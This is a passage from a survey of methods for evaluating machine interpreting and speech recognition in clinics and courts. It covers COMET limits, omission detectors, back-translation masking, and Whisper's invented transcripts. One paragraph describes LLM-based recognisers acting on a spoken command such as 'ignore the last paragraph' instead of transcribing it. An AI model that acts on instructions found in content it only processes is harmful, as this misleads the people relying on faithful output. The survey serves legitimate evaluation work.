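Downie and Moorkens argue that better agreement with human raters would not solve the problem, because every automatic score assumes that quality means how far the target reflects some set of features in the source. This definition leaves out what the participants were trying to do and whether the interpreting helped them do it. Automatic scores do tend to agree better with people who use highly structured marking schemes, but Downie and Moorkens say this is because such schemes make people judge more like machines. They conclude that automatic scores alone are not viable measures of the quality of any interpreting.

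This argument is strongest for a conference or a church service, where a good interpreter may depart from the source to help the audience. It is weaker for a court or a clinic, where professional codes make faithfulness to the source the interpreter's central duty. Whether "fifteen" became "fifty" is the kind of narrow question that Downie and Moorkens think such scores address, but the scores are often unreliable even for this.

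Downie and Moorkens accept that automatic scores can help to compare translation systems and to look for patterns in large collections of interpreting. The 2025 contest supports using them to compare systems, at least for written text. A buyer with five products could run the same recordings through all of them, drop the two that score far below the rest, and pay experts to mark the other three. The target language and scoring method must be the same for every product, and a lead of a point or two should be disregarded, because a single reversed negation barely changes the average score.

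Braun and Singureanu suggest using automatic scores to screen large volumes of output and having people do the detailed marking and safety checks. In their own examples, reviewing every output with a COMET score below 50 would catch the silence, the lone "Children" and the two garbled questions. The other three outputs in the table would pass, including the changed question about the officer. This threshold would mostly catch outputs that a listener would have noticed anyway and miss those that sound like normal speech. Experts therefore also need to mark a random sample of the high-scoring output, because the serious errors in that sample are the only evidence of how many the screening misses.

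## Finding what is missing or added

In the Surrey mock trial, a translated sentence that turned a permission into a possibility still got a COMET score of 92. To catch errors that a general quality score misses, researchers have built detectors that each look for one kind of error, such as a missing phrase or a changed number. A detector's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors.

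These detectors compare the translation with a transcript, so they can't catch a dose that the speech recogniser has already got wrong.

### Rules for numbers, units and names

The simplest detectors use lists. *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) describes one for units of measurement in English–German translation. It lists the acceptable German words for each English unit, so "feet" may become "Fuß" but not "Meter". If the English contains a unit and the German contains none of its acceptable translations, the program flags the translation.

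In the first version, 72% of the alarms were correct. Phrases like "missed by a mile" caused false alarms, so Raunak and colleagues limited the check to units that follow a number, which raised precision to 94%. Adding missing words to the table, such as *Morgen* for "acres", raised it to 100%. They then ran seven detectors of this kind on three companies' translations of 100,000 news sentences, and found 318 errors in Google's output, 54 in Amazon's and 25 in Microsoft's. One German translation gave the distance students should keep from each other as six metres instead of six feet. The translations date from 2021, so the counts are weak evidence about current products.

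General scores are a poor substitute for such rules. Raunak and colleagues scored a million translations with a version of COMET that needs no reference. The 100,000 lowest-scoring translations contained three of 100 known unit errors, while a random 100,000 would have contained about ten.

The rules achieve high precision by ignoring doubtful cases, and nobody measured how many errors they miss. For example, the detector for missing content matches words between the two texts. In a sentence of fewer than 50 words, it flags an omission only if more than ten content words are unmatched. The nurse's whole instruction has about eight content words, so the detector would not flag a translation that left out all of them.

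The number detector allows for changes of format, such as "2:00" becoming "14:00". On new text, 92.5% of its alarms were correct, and the false ones came from oddly written fractions. It looks for digits in the source, so a clinic would first have to convert spelled-out numbers in a transcript, such as "fifteen", to digits. None of the seven detectors covers drug names or negations. A clinic could make a similar table of brand and generic drug names, but negations are harder to check, because a good translation of "don't stop taking it" may be "keep taking it".

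### Deleting a phrase to test for an omission

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, use a translation model to find omissions without a reference translation. In their method, contrastive conditioning, the model calculates how probable a translation is given the full source and given the source with a phrase removed. If the translation leaves out that phrase, it should be more probable given the shortened source.

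1. A grammar parser divides the source into phrases, and the program makes a shortened source for each phrase by deleting it.
2. A translation model calculates the probability of each word of the translation, given the full source and the words before it. This need not be the model that produced the translation.
3. The program averages the logarithms of these probabilities. For a source X and a translation Y of n words, score(Y|X) = (1/n) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).
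4. The program repeats this for each shortened source. If a shortened source gives a higher score than the full one, the deleted phrase is probably missing from the translation.

Suppose the nurse says, "Take fifteen millilitres at night," and the system produces "Tome quince mililitros", which omits "at night". The calculation below uses invented probabilities and counts the full stop as a word.

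| Source given to the model | Tome | quince | mililitros | Full stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take fifteen millilitres at night." | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.68 |
| "Take fifteen millilitres." | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.13 |
| "Take millilitres at night." | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.81 |

Given the full source, the model assigns a high probability to "por la noche" after "mililitros" and a low probability to a full stop there. Deleting "at night" from the source makes the full stop likely and raises the score, so the program flags "at night". Deleting "fifteen" lowers the score, because nothing in the source then corresponds to "quince".

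To find additions, the program swaps the languages. If the Spanish adds "durante una semana" ("for a week"), the program deletes phrases from the Spanish and uses a Spanish-to-English model to calculate the probability of the nurse's English sentence. With the added phrase, "for a week" is likely to follow "at night", so the full stop might have a probability of only 0.1. Without the phrase, that probability might be 0.9. If every other word has a probability of 0.9, deleting the phrase raises the score from −0.47 to −0.11, and the program flags the phrase.

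The published version has two limitations that matter in a clinic. First, it can't test "stop" alone in "stop and call us", so it would probably miss the omission that puts the nurse's patient at risk. This is because it deletes a word only together with everything that depends on it grammatically, and in the parser's scheme "call us" depends on "stop". Second, it never tests "not" alone, because it considers only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, numeral, adverb or interjection, and the scheme classes "not" as a particle.

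Vamvas and Sennrich tested the method on machine translations from 2020 in which professionals had marked the errors.

| | Omissions: recall | Omissions: precision | Additions: recall | Additions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 18.8% | 22.3% | 15.0% | 4.0% |
| Chinese to English | 62.0% | 25.8% | 40.6% | 1.7% |

About three in four omission alarms, and nearly all addition alarms, did not match an error the annotators had marked. Some of these alarms were correct because the annotators had also missed omissions. When linguists checked the flagged words directly, they confirmed 36% of the omissions in English–German but only 14% in Chinese–English, and hardly any additions. Grammatical differences between the languages seem to have caused many of the false alarms.

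A newer method from the same group works better on additions. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) compares words by meaning, as BERTScore does, but directly between the source and the translation. Each word's score is 1 minus its similarity to the closest word in the other text. A high score marks a source word as a likely omission and a target word as a likely addition. Repeated names and common words produce false matches in a long text, so the program compares large blocks first, discards pairs of blocks that don't match, and repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks until it reaches single words.

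Wastl and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty word as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On whole documents, the method scored 0.87 for omissions and 0.86 for additions in English–German, and 0.79 and 0.77 in Japanese–Chinese.

Because omissions are rare, a detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 sentences in 1,000 contain an omission, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 20% of the rest. It finds 16 omissions and raises 196 false alarms. Like BERTScore, word matching is likely to miss a wrong dose.

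### Signals from inside the translation model

The model that produced a translation also holds evidence of how it did so. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested such evidence on translations in 18 directions by NLLB-200, a freely available model from Meta. Professional translators marked the hallucinations and omissions in them. The resulting benchmark has 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), which also uses it. Dale and colleagues chose many of the translations because they looked faulty, so the benchmark doesn't show how often such errors occur.

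One signal is the model's confidence, the average log-probability it gave to its own output. Another measures how much the source contributed to each word of the translation, since a word with little contribution from the source may be made up. A third measures how much the model used each source word, which should reveal words it ignored. The table gives the AUC for ranking whole sentences by how serious the fault is, averaged over all 18 directions. It also includes LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of the source sentence and its translation.

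| Signal | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Source's contribution to each output word | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Use of each source word | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| LaBSE (outside the model) | 0.78 | 0.64 |

No signal in the table is good at both tasks. Confidence detects omissions only about as well as guessing, so a system that warned users only when its confidence was low would give little protection against missing content. Relying on confidence also produces false alarms on short or unusual text. For example, the model correctly copied the one-word sentence "Kemet." into Spanish but had little confidence in it.

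The internal signals lost less performance than the outside method in languages with little training data. When Dale and colleagues looked for both faults together, the AUC for confidence was 0.69 in widely used languages and 0.67 in Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The AUC for an outside method that tests whether the source and translation imply each other fell from 0.79 to 0.52. Internal signals would therefore be most useful to a clinic for patients whose languages have the weakest outside checks. The clinic would need the developer's help to get them, since commercial services generally deliver only the translation.

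### Asking questions about the translation

A nurse who can't read Spanish can't check a Spanish phrase flagged as a possible error. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) instead gives an English speaker questions and answers in English. A language model first lists the facts in the source, and a second program discards any that the source contradicts. Another language model writes questions from the source and the remaining facts, then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation of the output. A difference between the two answers suggests an error.

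The result for the version of the nurse's instruction with the wrong dose might look like this. The last column shows F1, one of the measures Ki and colleagues use to compare answers. Here it depends on the share of words the answers have in common.

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much should the patient take? | fifteen millilitres | fifty millilitres | 0.5 |
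| When should the patient take it? | at night | at night | 1 |
| What should the patient do about a rash? | stop and call us | stop and call us | 1 |

A nurse would immediately see the problem in the first row, but not from the average of 0.83. In the version that drops "stop", the last answer would be "call us", with an F1 of 0.67, and the average would be even higher, at 0.89. The questions also come from the source, so none would cover how many days to take the medicine. An invented "for a week" would show up only if it appeared in another answer, such as "at night for a week".

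Ki and colleagues first tested this on COVID-19 texts in five languages, using GPT-4o to plant errors in the translations. The average F1 was 0.82 for spelling mistakes and 0.50 for changes of meaning. The method had trouble with intensifiers, such as "small" becoming "very small", which court interpreter exams test specifically. The gap was much smaller for real errors in biomedical translations, with scores of 0.74 for translations with only neutral errors and 0.69 for those with critical ones.

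Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each of these translations. The best version of AskQE agreed with professional annotators 75.8% of the time, and the best rival 68.9%. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, reached 74.2%. The program wrote only 3.4 questions per translation on average, so this rule must have accepted almost everything. Accepting every translation would therefore probably have scored about as well as AskQE.

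### What back-translation hides and creates

AskQE relies on back-translation. Ki and colleagues argue that a good back-translation system is unlikely to mask an error, and that at worst it will introduce new ones and make users too cautious.

Back-translation introduces new errors. "Su hijo" is correct Spanish for "your son", but it can also mean "his son" or "her son", so "Your son needs surgery" could come back as "His son needs surgery" and worry a nurse for no reason.

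But back-translation can also hide errors. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) cites early research in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. Ambiguity is one cause. When a lawyer said "You may read it", the Surrey system produced Romanian that meant "Maybe you read it", which could come back as the lawyer's original words. The system also addressed the court with the informal Romanian "you", which would come back as "you" because English doesn't distinguish formal from informal.

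A back-translation model can also correct a mistake by writing what usually appears in such texts. Oksanen measured this with farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, which resemble medical instructions in their reliance on numbers, conditions and prohibitions. A small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated texts containing 5,332 planted errors back into English. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test. Separately, the same model was trained as a checker to compare the English with the translation and report differences. The table shows the share of errors that stayed visible in the back-translation or that the trained checker reported.

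| Planted error | Back-translation, before training | Back-translation, after training | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| Opposite word ("on" for "off") | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Weakened obligation ("should" for "must") | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Lost negation | 85% | 66% | 98% |

Training made back-translation worse at revealing changes in meaning. In one Estonian manual, the altered text said that users *should* collect used oil, but the trained model translated this back as "must". Training also raised the model's COMET score on unaltered text from 80.0 to 84.9, so a developer who relied on that score would have thought the model had improved. Similarly, a hospital that trained a back-translation system on its own leaflets might get one that gives the standard dose even when the patient heard a different one.

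Even the untrained model hid or garbled 15% of lost negations. The argument that back-translation rarely masks errors therefore holds reasonably well for numbers, but not for negations. Masking also affects benchmarks such as *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), in which a judge grades the back-translation against the original, because the judge cannot penalize an error that disappears in the back-translation.

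Back-translation can also automatically select translations for review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used it this way on English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The most suspicious 20% of translations contained 67% of the major errors, and 23% of the translations in that group had a major error. The sample had unusually many risky passages, and a score that used no back-translation did slightly better.

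### Planted errors and real ones

Oksanen's trained checker caught 91% of all planted errors, but 19 of the 20 alarms Oksanen examined on genuine Finnish translations were false. In half of the 20, the checker had treated the normal Finnish way of expressing an obligation as meaning "should". It also detected mainly the kinds of change it had seen in training. It missed every change from newton metres to newtons, and it caught only 4% to 55% of numbers divided by ten, depending on the training run.

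A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught every planted change to them. It also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator. For unaltered translations, the rule's alarm rate is 0.8% in the text but 8.0% in a table. Only the lower figure can be right, because the rule and the checker together flagged 4.0%. Using the rule and the checker together makes sense, provided someone adapts the rule to each language's number formats.

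Larger language models also detect planted errors better than real ones. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked models whether English–German translations contained a critical error. The error categories included names, numbers, negations, health risks and toxic language. Scores ranged from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Without special training, GPT-4o scored 0.95 on *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), where a language model had planted the errors, but only 0.33 on a set of translations from a 2021 contest. GPT-4o-mini, after training on about 170,000 examples, still scored only 0.51 on the 2021 set. Chopra and colleagues attribute the difference to subtler changes of meaning in the 2021 set and clearer labels in *SynCED-EnDe*. Current models would probably do better on both sets, but a vendor's detection rate on planted errors would still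 be a poor guide to its rate on real ones.

Two earlier results support this. Vamvas and Sennrich trained a comparison detector on artificial omissions, and it found only 6% to 9% of real ones. Dale and colleagues induced hallucinations by weakening the model's link to the source, and the internal signal that best detected real hallucinations was not the best at detecting the induced ones.

The prompt's wording also matters. Some of Chopra and colleagues' prompts told the model to answer "no error" when uncertain, which is the wrong default for a clinic. Models may also be worse at noticing missing content than wrong content. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three versions of the Qwen2.5 model reviewed lists of acceptable answers. They caught 71% to 86% of wrong entries but only 10% to 38% of missing ones, and the version that found the most missing entries also proposed many that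 didn't belong. Checking a translation should be easier, because the model can compare it with the source. Even so, asking the model to check the translation for each source phrase in turn seems safer than asking whether anything is missing.

### Deliberate condensing

A detector can't determine whether a difference it finds matters. Most of the methods would probably flag a change from "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" to "electrical appliances", whatever the setting. Because contrastive conditioning tests interjections, it may also flag a dropped "well".

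Helpful additions cause the same difficulty. HalOmi's annotators marked "de Representantes" as a hallucination when the model translated the US "House" as "Cámara de Representantes", although the full phrase is the chamber's normal Spanish name. Oksanen points out that translators of manuals also change content on purpose, sometimes by agreement with the manufacturer, and that a program that compares two texts can't distinguish such changes from mistakes.

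The last column of the table below shows how each method would probably treat the list of appliances. Where no test covers a case, the entry is a judgment based on how the method works.

| Method | Missing phrase | Invented phrase | Wrong number | Lost negation | "Electrical appliances" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for numbers and units | Only if it contains a number or unit | Rarely | Yes | No | No alarm |
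| Contrastive conditioning | Sometimes, with many false alarms | Mostly false alarms | Sometimes, as an omission | Not if the word is "not" | Alarm |
| Word matching | Often | Often | Probably not | Possibly | Weak alarm |
| Internal signals | Often, from unused source words | Often, from low confidence | Untested | Untested | Alarm |
| Questions and answers | If a question covers it | If it enters an answer | Yes, if the user reads the answers | If a question covers it | Different answers, which the user can judge |
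| Trained checker | Yes for planted errors | Untested | Mostly | Yes for planted errors | Alarm |
| Reading a back-translation | Usually | Usually | Usually | Often, but the model may restore it | Visible, and the reader can judge |

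## Errors that come from the sound of speech

An evaluator can expose the recogniser's mistakes by having a person write the transcript instead. But even a perfect transcript normally doesn't show which words the nurse stressed, how long she paused, or that the patient's daughter was talking at the same time. To find errors caused by missing these details, a person or a program has to check the recording.

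### Misheard words

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. It adds up the words that the recogniser substituted (S), inserted (I) and deleted (D), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + I + D) ÷ N × 100

The nurse's instruction has 15 words, so writing "fifty" for "fifteen" gives an error rate of 6.7%, the same as dropping the first "and". *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) points out that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another. It proposes counting errors only in a fixed list of 19,373 terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. This would catch the swapped drug, but presumably not a wrong number or a missing "not".

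Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" being transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". Two clinicians compared correct and automatic transcripts of 298 patient remarks, taken from calls after cataract surgery and from mock consultations with a GP, and judged whether the automatic version would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their judgments poorly, and scores that compare meaning, such as BLEURT, did only somewhat better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt tuned on the clinicians' ratings, matched the rating the clinicians agreed on in 90% of 50 test cases. The clinicians' own first ratings matched it in 94% and 80%. The method needs a correct transcript for comparison, so it can't be used to catch errors during a visit, only in testing.

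Some medical terms sound almost alike. *MedSpeak* (2026) names "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) as a pair that recognisers confuse. Giving the recogniser a list of likely words helps somewhat. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), by Xie, Song and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker NIO, matched drivers' speech by sound against millions of place names. In one city, the share of place names recognised correctly rose from 82.6% to 88.1%. A hospital could supply its own list of drug names, but it should still expect the recogniser to get some wrong.

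Results also depend heavily on who is speaking. Xie and colleagues tested seven recognisers, including their own, and found error rates of 0.6% to 2.4% on a standard set of read Mandarin but 20% to 34% on difficult recordings of Sichuanese, a Chinese dialect. (For Chinese, these rates count characters, not words.) In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used free recogniser from OpenAI. Its error rate was 3.5% on English audiobooks, 31.8% on real Malaysian speech without added noise, and 34.5% on real speech with added noise. Malaysian speakers often mix several languages in one sentence, and this seems to have caused more difficulty than the noise.

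*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial speech recognisers on people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and on a control group. The recognisers got 12% to 17% of words wrong for speakers with aphasia and 6% to 9% for the control group. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current error rates may be lower, but a stroke clinic should not assume the gap has closed.

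### Boundaries, speakers and languages

Researchers usually remove punctuation before they calculate a word error rate. If a recogniser gets every word right but moves the nurse's full stop to after "rash", it therefore scores 0%, even though a rash is now a reason to take another dose.

Recognisers also split one remark into several pieces or run several remarks together. In an example from Ellis and colleagues, a patient gives a date of birth in 1973, with an "uh" before the year. The recogniser ends its second piece at "nineteen", and the rest of the year is missing. A system that translates each piece as it arrives might treat "nineteen" as a complete number.

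Counting word errors also fails to detect words assigned to the wrong person. Suppose the patient's sister says, "I'm allergic to penicillin," and the system presents this as the patient's own statement. Every word is correct, but the doctor may avoid the best drug for the patient. Attributing the patient's allergy to the sister could be far more dangerous, because the doctor might then prescribe penicillin. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) lists dialogue between several people, background noise and specialised terms among the conditions that make clinical speech recognition worse, and adds that developers often test under controlled conditions instead.

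Recognisers built on large language models sometimes translate part of a mixed-language sentence when they should transcribe it. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) collects such cases, along with others in which the recogniser acts on a spoken command, repeats itself or leaves out most of what was said. If a lawyer reads aloud a message that says "ignore the last paragraph", an interpreter translates those words, but the recogniser might act on them. The cases were chosen because a model failed on them, so they can't show how often these errors happen.

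### Text invented during silence

In the best-known study of invented transcripts, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 recordings through an early version of Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings averaged ten seconds and came from interviews with Americans, some of whom had aphasia. Because the invented text tended to differ between runs, the researchers looked for long differences between the two transcripts of each recording and checked them by hand.

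Invented phrases or sentences appeared in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. At that rate, a 20-minute consultation would contain one or two. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs.

Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained at least one of three kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual content or stereotypes | 19% | A story about rescuing a cat acquires a "blood-soaked stroller" |
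| False names, relationships or illnesses | 13% | A remark about a rescuer gains a worker in "critical shock" |
| False authority | 8% | A retelling of Cinderella ends with "Thank you for watching!" |

A patient who hears "thank you for watching" from a nurse will know that something has gone wrong. Other invented phrases are harder to notice because they fit the conversation. Mei and colleagues quote an example where a speaker described a viral illness and then appeared to add, "I didn't take any medication, I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A translation system would pass on this claim even though the drug doesn't exist.

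Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the cause was these speakers' longer pauses, which leave the recogniser with background noise and no words. However, pauses took up only slightly more of the recordings with inventions (29% on average) than of those without (26%). Later work by Mei and colleagues gives some further support. They edited a set of recordings, for example by adding silence, and found 85 inventions for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group. In unedited recordings, they had confirmed only three for the control group.

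After OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced inventions when retested that December. Retesting these earlier failures couldn't reveal new ones. In a separate sample of 250 recordings, mostly of people with aphasia, Koenecke and colleagues found one new invention. With so few recordings, the rate of new inventions could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

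They found no comparable inventions from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI on the same 187 recordings, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser could have failed on different ones. Mei and colleagues provide better evidence, because they checked a wider set of recordings and again found inventions only in Whisper.

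### How later recognisers fare

Later recognisers do invent text, at least when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, tested three recent recognisers on noise. Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25% to 29% of the files. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. Zolkepli reports that the same model produced words for 61.9% of room-noise clips and 97% of music clips.

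Xie and colleagues report far lower rates on recordings that do contain speech. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Source | Recogniser | What counted as invention | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, 2023 | Invented phrases in recordings of speech | 1.4% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Any words on room noise | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Any output on room noise, even a full stop | 100% |
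| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Three recent models | Any text on noise | 25–29% |
| Xie and colleagues | Seven recent models | English output over 50% too long, with almost no correct words | 0.007–0.014% |
| Xie and colleagues | Seven recent models | The same, for mixed Mandarin and English | 0.26–1.8% |

The figure of 0.007% is less reassuring than it looks because the definition used by Xie and colleagues excludes output that still contains many correct words. Most of the inventions in the 2023 study came after a correct transcript of what the person had said, so they wouldn't count. A system could transcribe a nurse's whole instruction and then add "for a week", and the addition wouldn't count either.

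Training a recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can also make it delete real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose training had included recordings without speech. It produced words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for standard Whisper. It also output nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli then trained models on both silence and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of these produced words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

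A vendor that advertises a low rate of invented text should also report how much real speech its system drops, because in a clinic a deleted "no" may be worse than an invented "thank you".

### One sentence, several meanings

Suppose a doctor says, "I didn't tell her to stop the tablets." The meaning depends on which word the doctor stresses. In the table below, capitals mark the stressed word, and the last column gives a Spanish translation that makes each meaning explicit.

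| Spoken English | What the listener infers | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No special stress | The doctor didn't give this advice | No le dije que dejara las pastillas. |
| "*I* didn't", with stress on I | Someone else told her | No fui yo quien le dijo que dejara las pastillas. |
| "tell HER" | The doctor told another person | No fue a ella a quien le dije que dejara las pastillas. |
| "to STOP" | The doctor told her something else, perhaps to take fewer | No le dije que dejara las pastillas, sino otra cosa. |
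| "the TABLETS" | The doctor told her to stop something else | No fueron las pastillas lo que le dije que dejara. |

Spoken Spanish could convey some of these differences through stress alone, but written Spanish needs different wording. If the patient later became ill, a hospital inquiry would want to know whether the doctor had denied giving the advice or blamed a colleague. A rater with only the English transcript would accept the first Spanish sentence for all five recordings, and might even mark "no fui yo quien" ("it wasn't I who") as an addition.

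Intonation can also determine whether a sentence is a question. In Spanish, "Tomó las pastillas" can mean "You took the tablets" or, with a rising voice and the same word order, "Did you take the tablets?" If the recogniser leaves out the question marks, the translation program may turn a lawyer's question into an accusation.

A model with access to the audio won't necessarily use it. The models tested in *Listening or Reading?* relied mainly on their own transcripts and made little use of the sound. Buyers who need emphasis preserved therefore have to test whether a system does this, whatever its design.

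Hesitations often disappear even earlier, during speech recognition. Mei and colleagues found that most of the six recognisers removed fillers such as "um" by default, and that Whisper sometimes removed repeated words. Evaluators commonly delete the same features from the correct transcript before scoring, so recognisers aren't penalised for omitting them. How much evaluators delete can even change which recogniser scores higher. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper scored better than Amazon's recogniser when the researchers cleaned the transcripts lightly, but worse when they cleaned them thoroughly.

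Tidy transcripts are useful for some purposes. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which version they preferred, and all six chose the one without fillers, fragments or repetitions because it best reflected what they had meant to say. A court, however, needs a transcript that keeps hesitations, since they affect how jurors judge a witness. An evaluator should therefore decide what the system ought to keep before choosing how to clean the transcripts.

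Testing whether a translation keeps the speaker's emotion requires listeners, because a transcript of a frightened patient may read just like that of a calm one. Testers could have an actor say one line in a calm, an angry and a frightened voice, then ask English speakers to identify the emotion in the original and Spanish speakers to identify it in the translation. If nine in ten English speakers hear fear in the frightened version and only four in ten Spanish speakers do, the system has lost some of it. The comparison with the original matters because the actor may not have been convincing.

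### Estimating quality from the audio

Automatic scores can also start from the sound. BLASER 2.0 converts the source speech and the translated speech into vectors, which are lists of numbers, in a space shared by many languages. Speech with similar meaning should end up close together, whatever the language. The simpler version of the score is the cosine similarity between the source vector s and the target vector t:

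similarity = (s · t) ÷ (|s| × |t|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A second version also learns from human ratings. Neither version needs a transcript or a reference translation. But each vector represents a whole stretch of speech, so a single wrong number in the translation may hardly change it.

SpeechQE takes a more direct approach by training a model to evaluate a translation from the source audio. If the recogniser has turned "fifteen" into "fifty", a model that processes the nurse's speech could detect the error, unlike a scorer that uses only the transcript. The model could also get the number wrong, particularly if it uses the same kind of audio encoder as the translation system.

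*Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment of simultaneous interpreting* (Wang and Wang, 2025) compared scoring from sound with scoring from text. Twelve students had interpreted a 12-minute English speech into Mandarin, and two experienced interpreters rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers cut the recordings into one-minute pieces, scored each piece automatically, and averaged the scores for each student. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, based on transcripts, had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. BLASER 2.0's scores, based on the audio, had a correlation of 0.63 for its simpler version and 0.62 for the version trained on ratings.

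With only 12 students, the difference between 0.66 and 0.63 is too small to be meaningful, because either correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to about 0.9. People had also checked the transcripts, so GPT-3.5's scores weren't affected by recognition errors, which are the main reason to score from audio. BLASER was at a disadvantage too, because the researchers cut both recordings at the same moments. Interpreters lag behind the speaker, so the start of each Mandarin piece often translated words from the previous minute of English.

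Wang and Wang also report that a combination of two audio-based BLASER scores and one text-based score explained about 47% of the variation in human ratings, after a correction for the number of scores used. But the plain average of their text-based scores correlated with the ratings at 0.74, which is equivalent to explaining about 51% of the variation after the same correction. Their data therefore provide little evidence that adding the audio-based scores helped.

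They also tried general speech models that had not been trained to represent speech and its translation similarly. One of these, Wav2Vec, gave every piece a similarity of 1.00, regardless of interpreting quality. They concluded that language models can't judge speech directly, but this is out of date because many now accept audio.

The study suggests that BLASER can help rank whole performances without transcripts. It doesn't show that BLASER can find a wrong dose, because the human raters gave one mark for 12 minutes of interpreting and nobody checked the scores against individual errors.

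### Recording a test set

Many collections of test speech rarely trigger these errors. Zolkepli searched seven collections for clips on which a recogniser transcribed non-speech as words or fell into a loop. The rate was 54.7% for AudioSet, a collection of unedited sound from YouTube. It was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but includes only segments trimmed to the speech, and 0.01% for carefully prepared read speech. A vendor who tests on clean, trimmed recordings could therefore truthfully report that its system almost never invents anything.

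Testers should therefore record in the place where people will use the system, with the phone or tablet where it would normally sit. A separate microphone on each speaker lets testers transcribe the speech accurately and tell who said what when people talk over each other. They can also run the system on both the close and distant recordings. Errors that appear only on the distant one probably come from the sound of the room.

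The recordings should keep every pause, including the silence before and after the conversation. Some situations may not arise by chance, so testers need to stage them:

| What to record | What it tests | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Footsteps, alarms, music and long silences | Invented text | Say nothing |
| Someone really saying "thank you" or "no" after a silence | Deleted speech | Translate it |
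| "Fifteen" and "fifty", or two similar drug names, in the same sentence | Misheard words | Translate the one spoken |
| A relative interrupting the patient | Wrong speaker | Keep the two people apart |
| A speaker who changes language mid-sentence | Wrong language | Translate everything that the listener needs |
| One sentence with the stress on different words | Lost emphasis | Convey each meaning |
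| A witness who hesitates and corrects a statement | Lost hesitation | Keep the hesitation for a court |

The speakers should include people with the accents, dialects and speech disorders of the system's likely users. Actors can record the staged sentences, but their imitations of accents or aphasia can't replace recordings of people who have them.

The correct transcript should mark fillers, false starts, pauses, speakers, languages and any stress that changes the meaning. The safest method is to have a person write it from the audio. Ellis and colleagues had Gemini draft some of their transcripts and had people correct them. This saves time, but a tired checker may overlook a wrong number that seems plausible, such as "fifty".

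Finally, testers should run each recording several times, because one accurate run doesn't show that the next will be accurate. In 2023, Whisper's transcripts of one recording of a person talking about bread and peanut butter included instructions for softened butter when it was run in April and for egg wash when it was run in May.

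## Dubbing and translated technical talks

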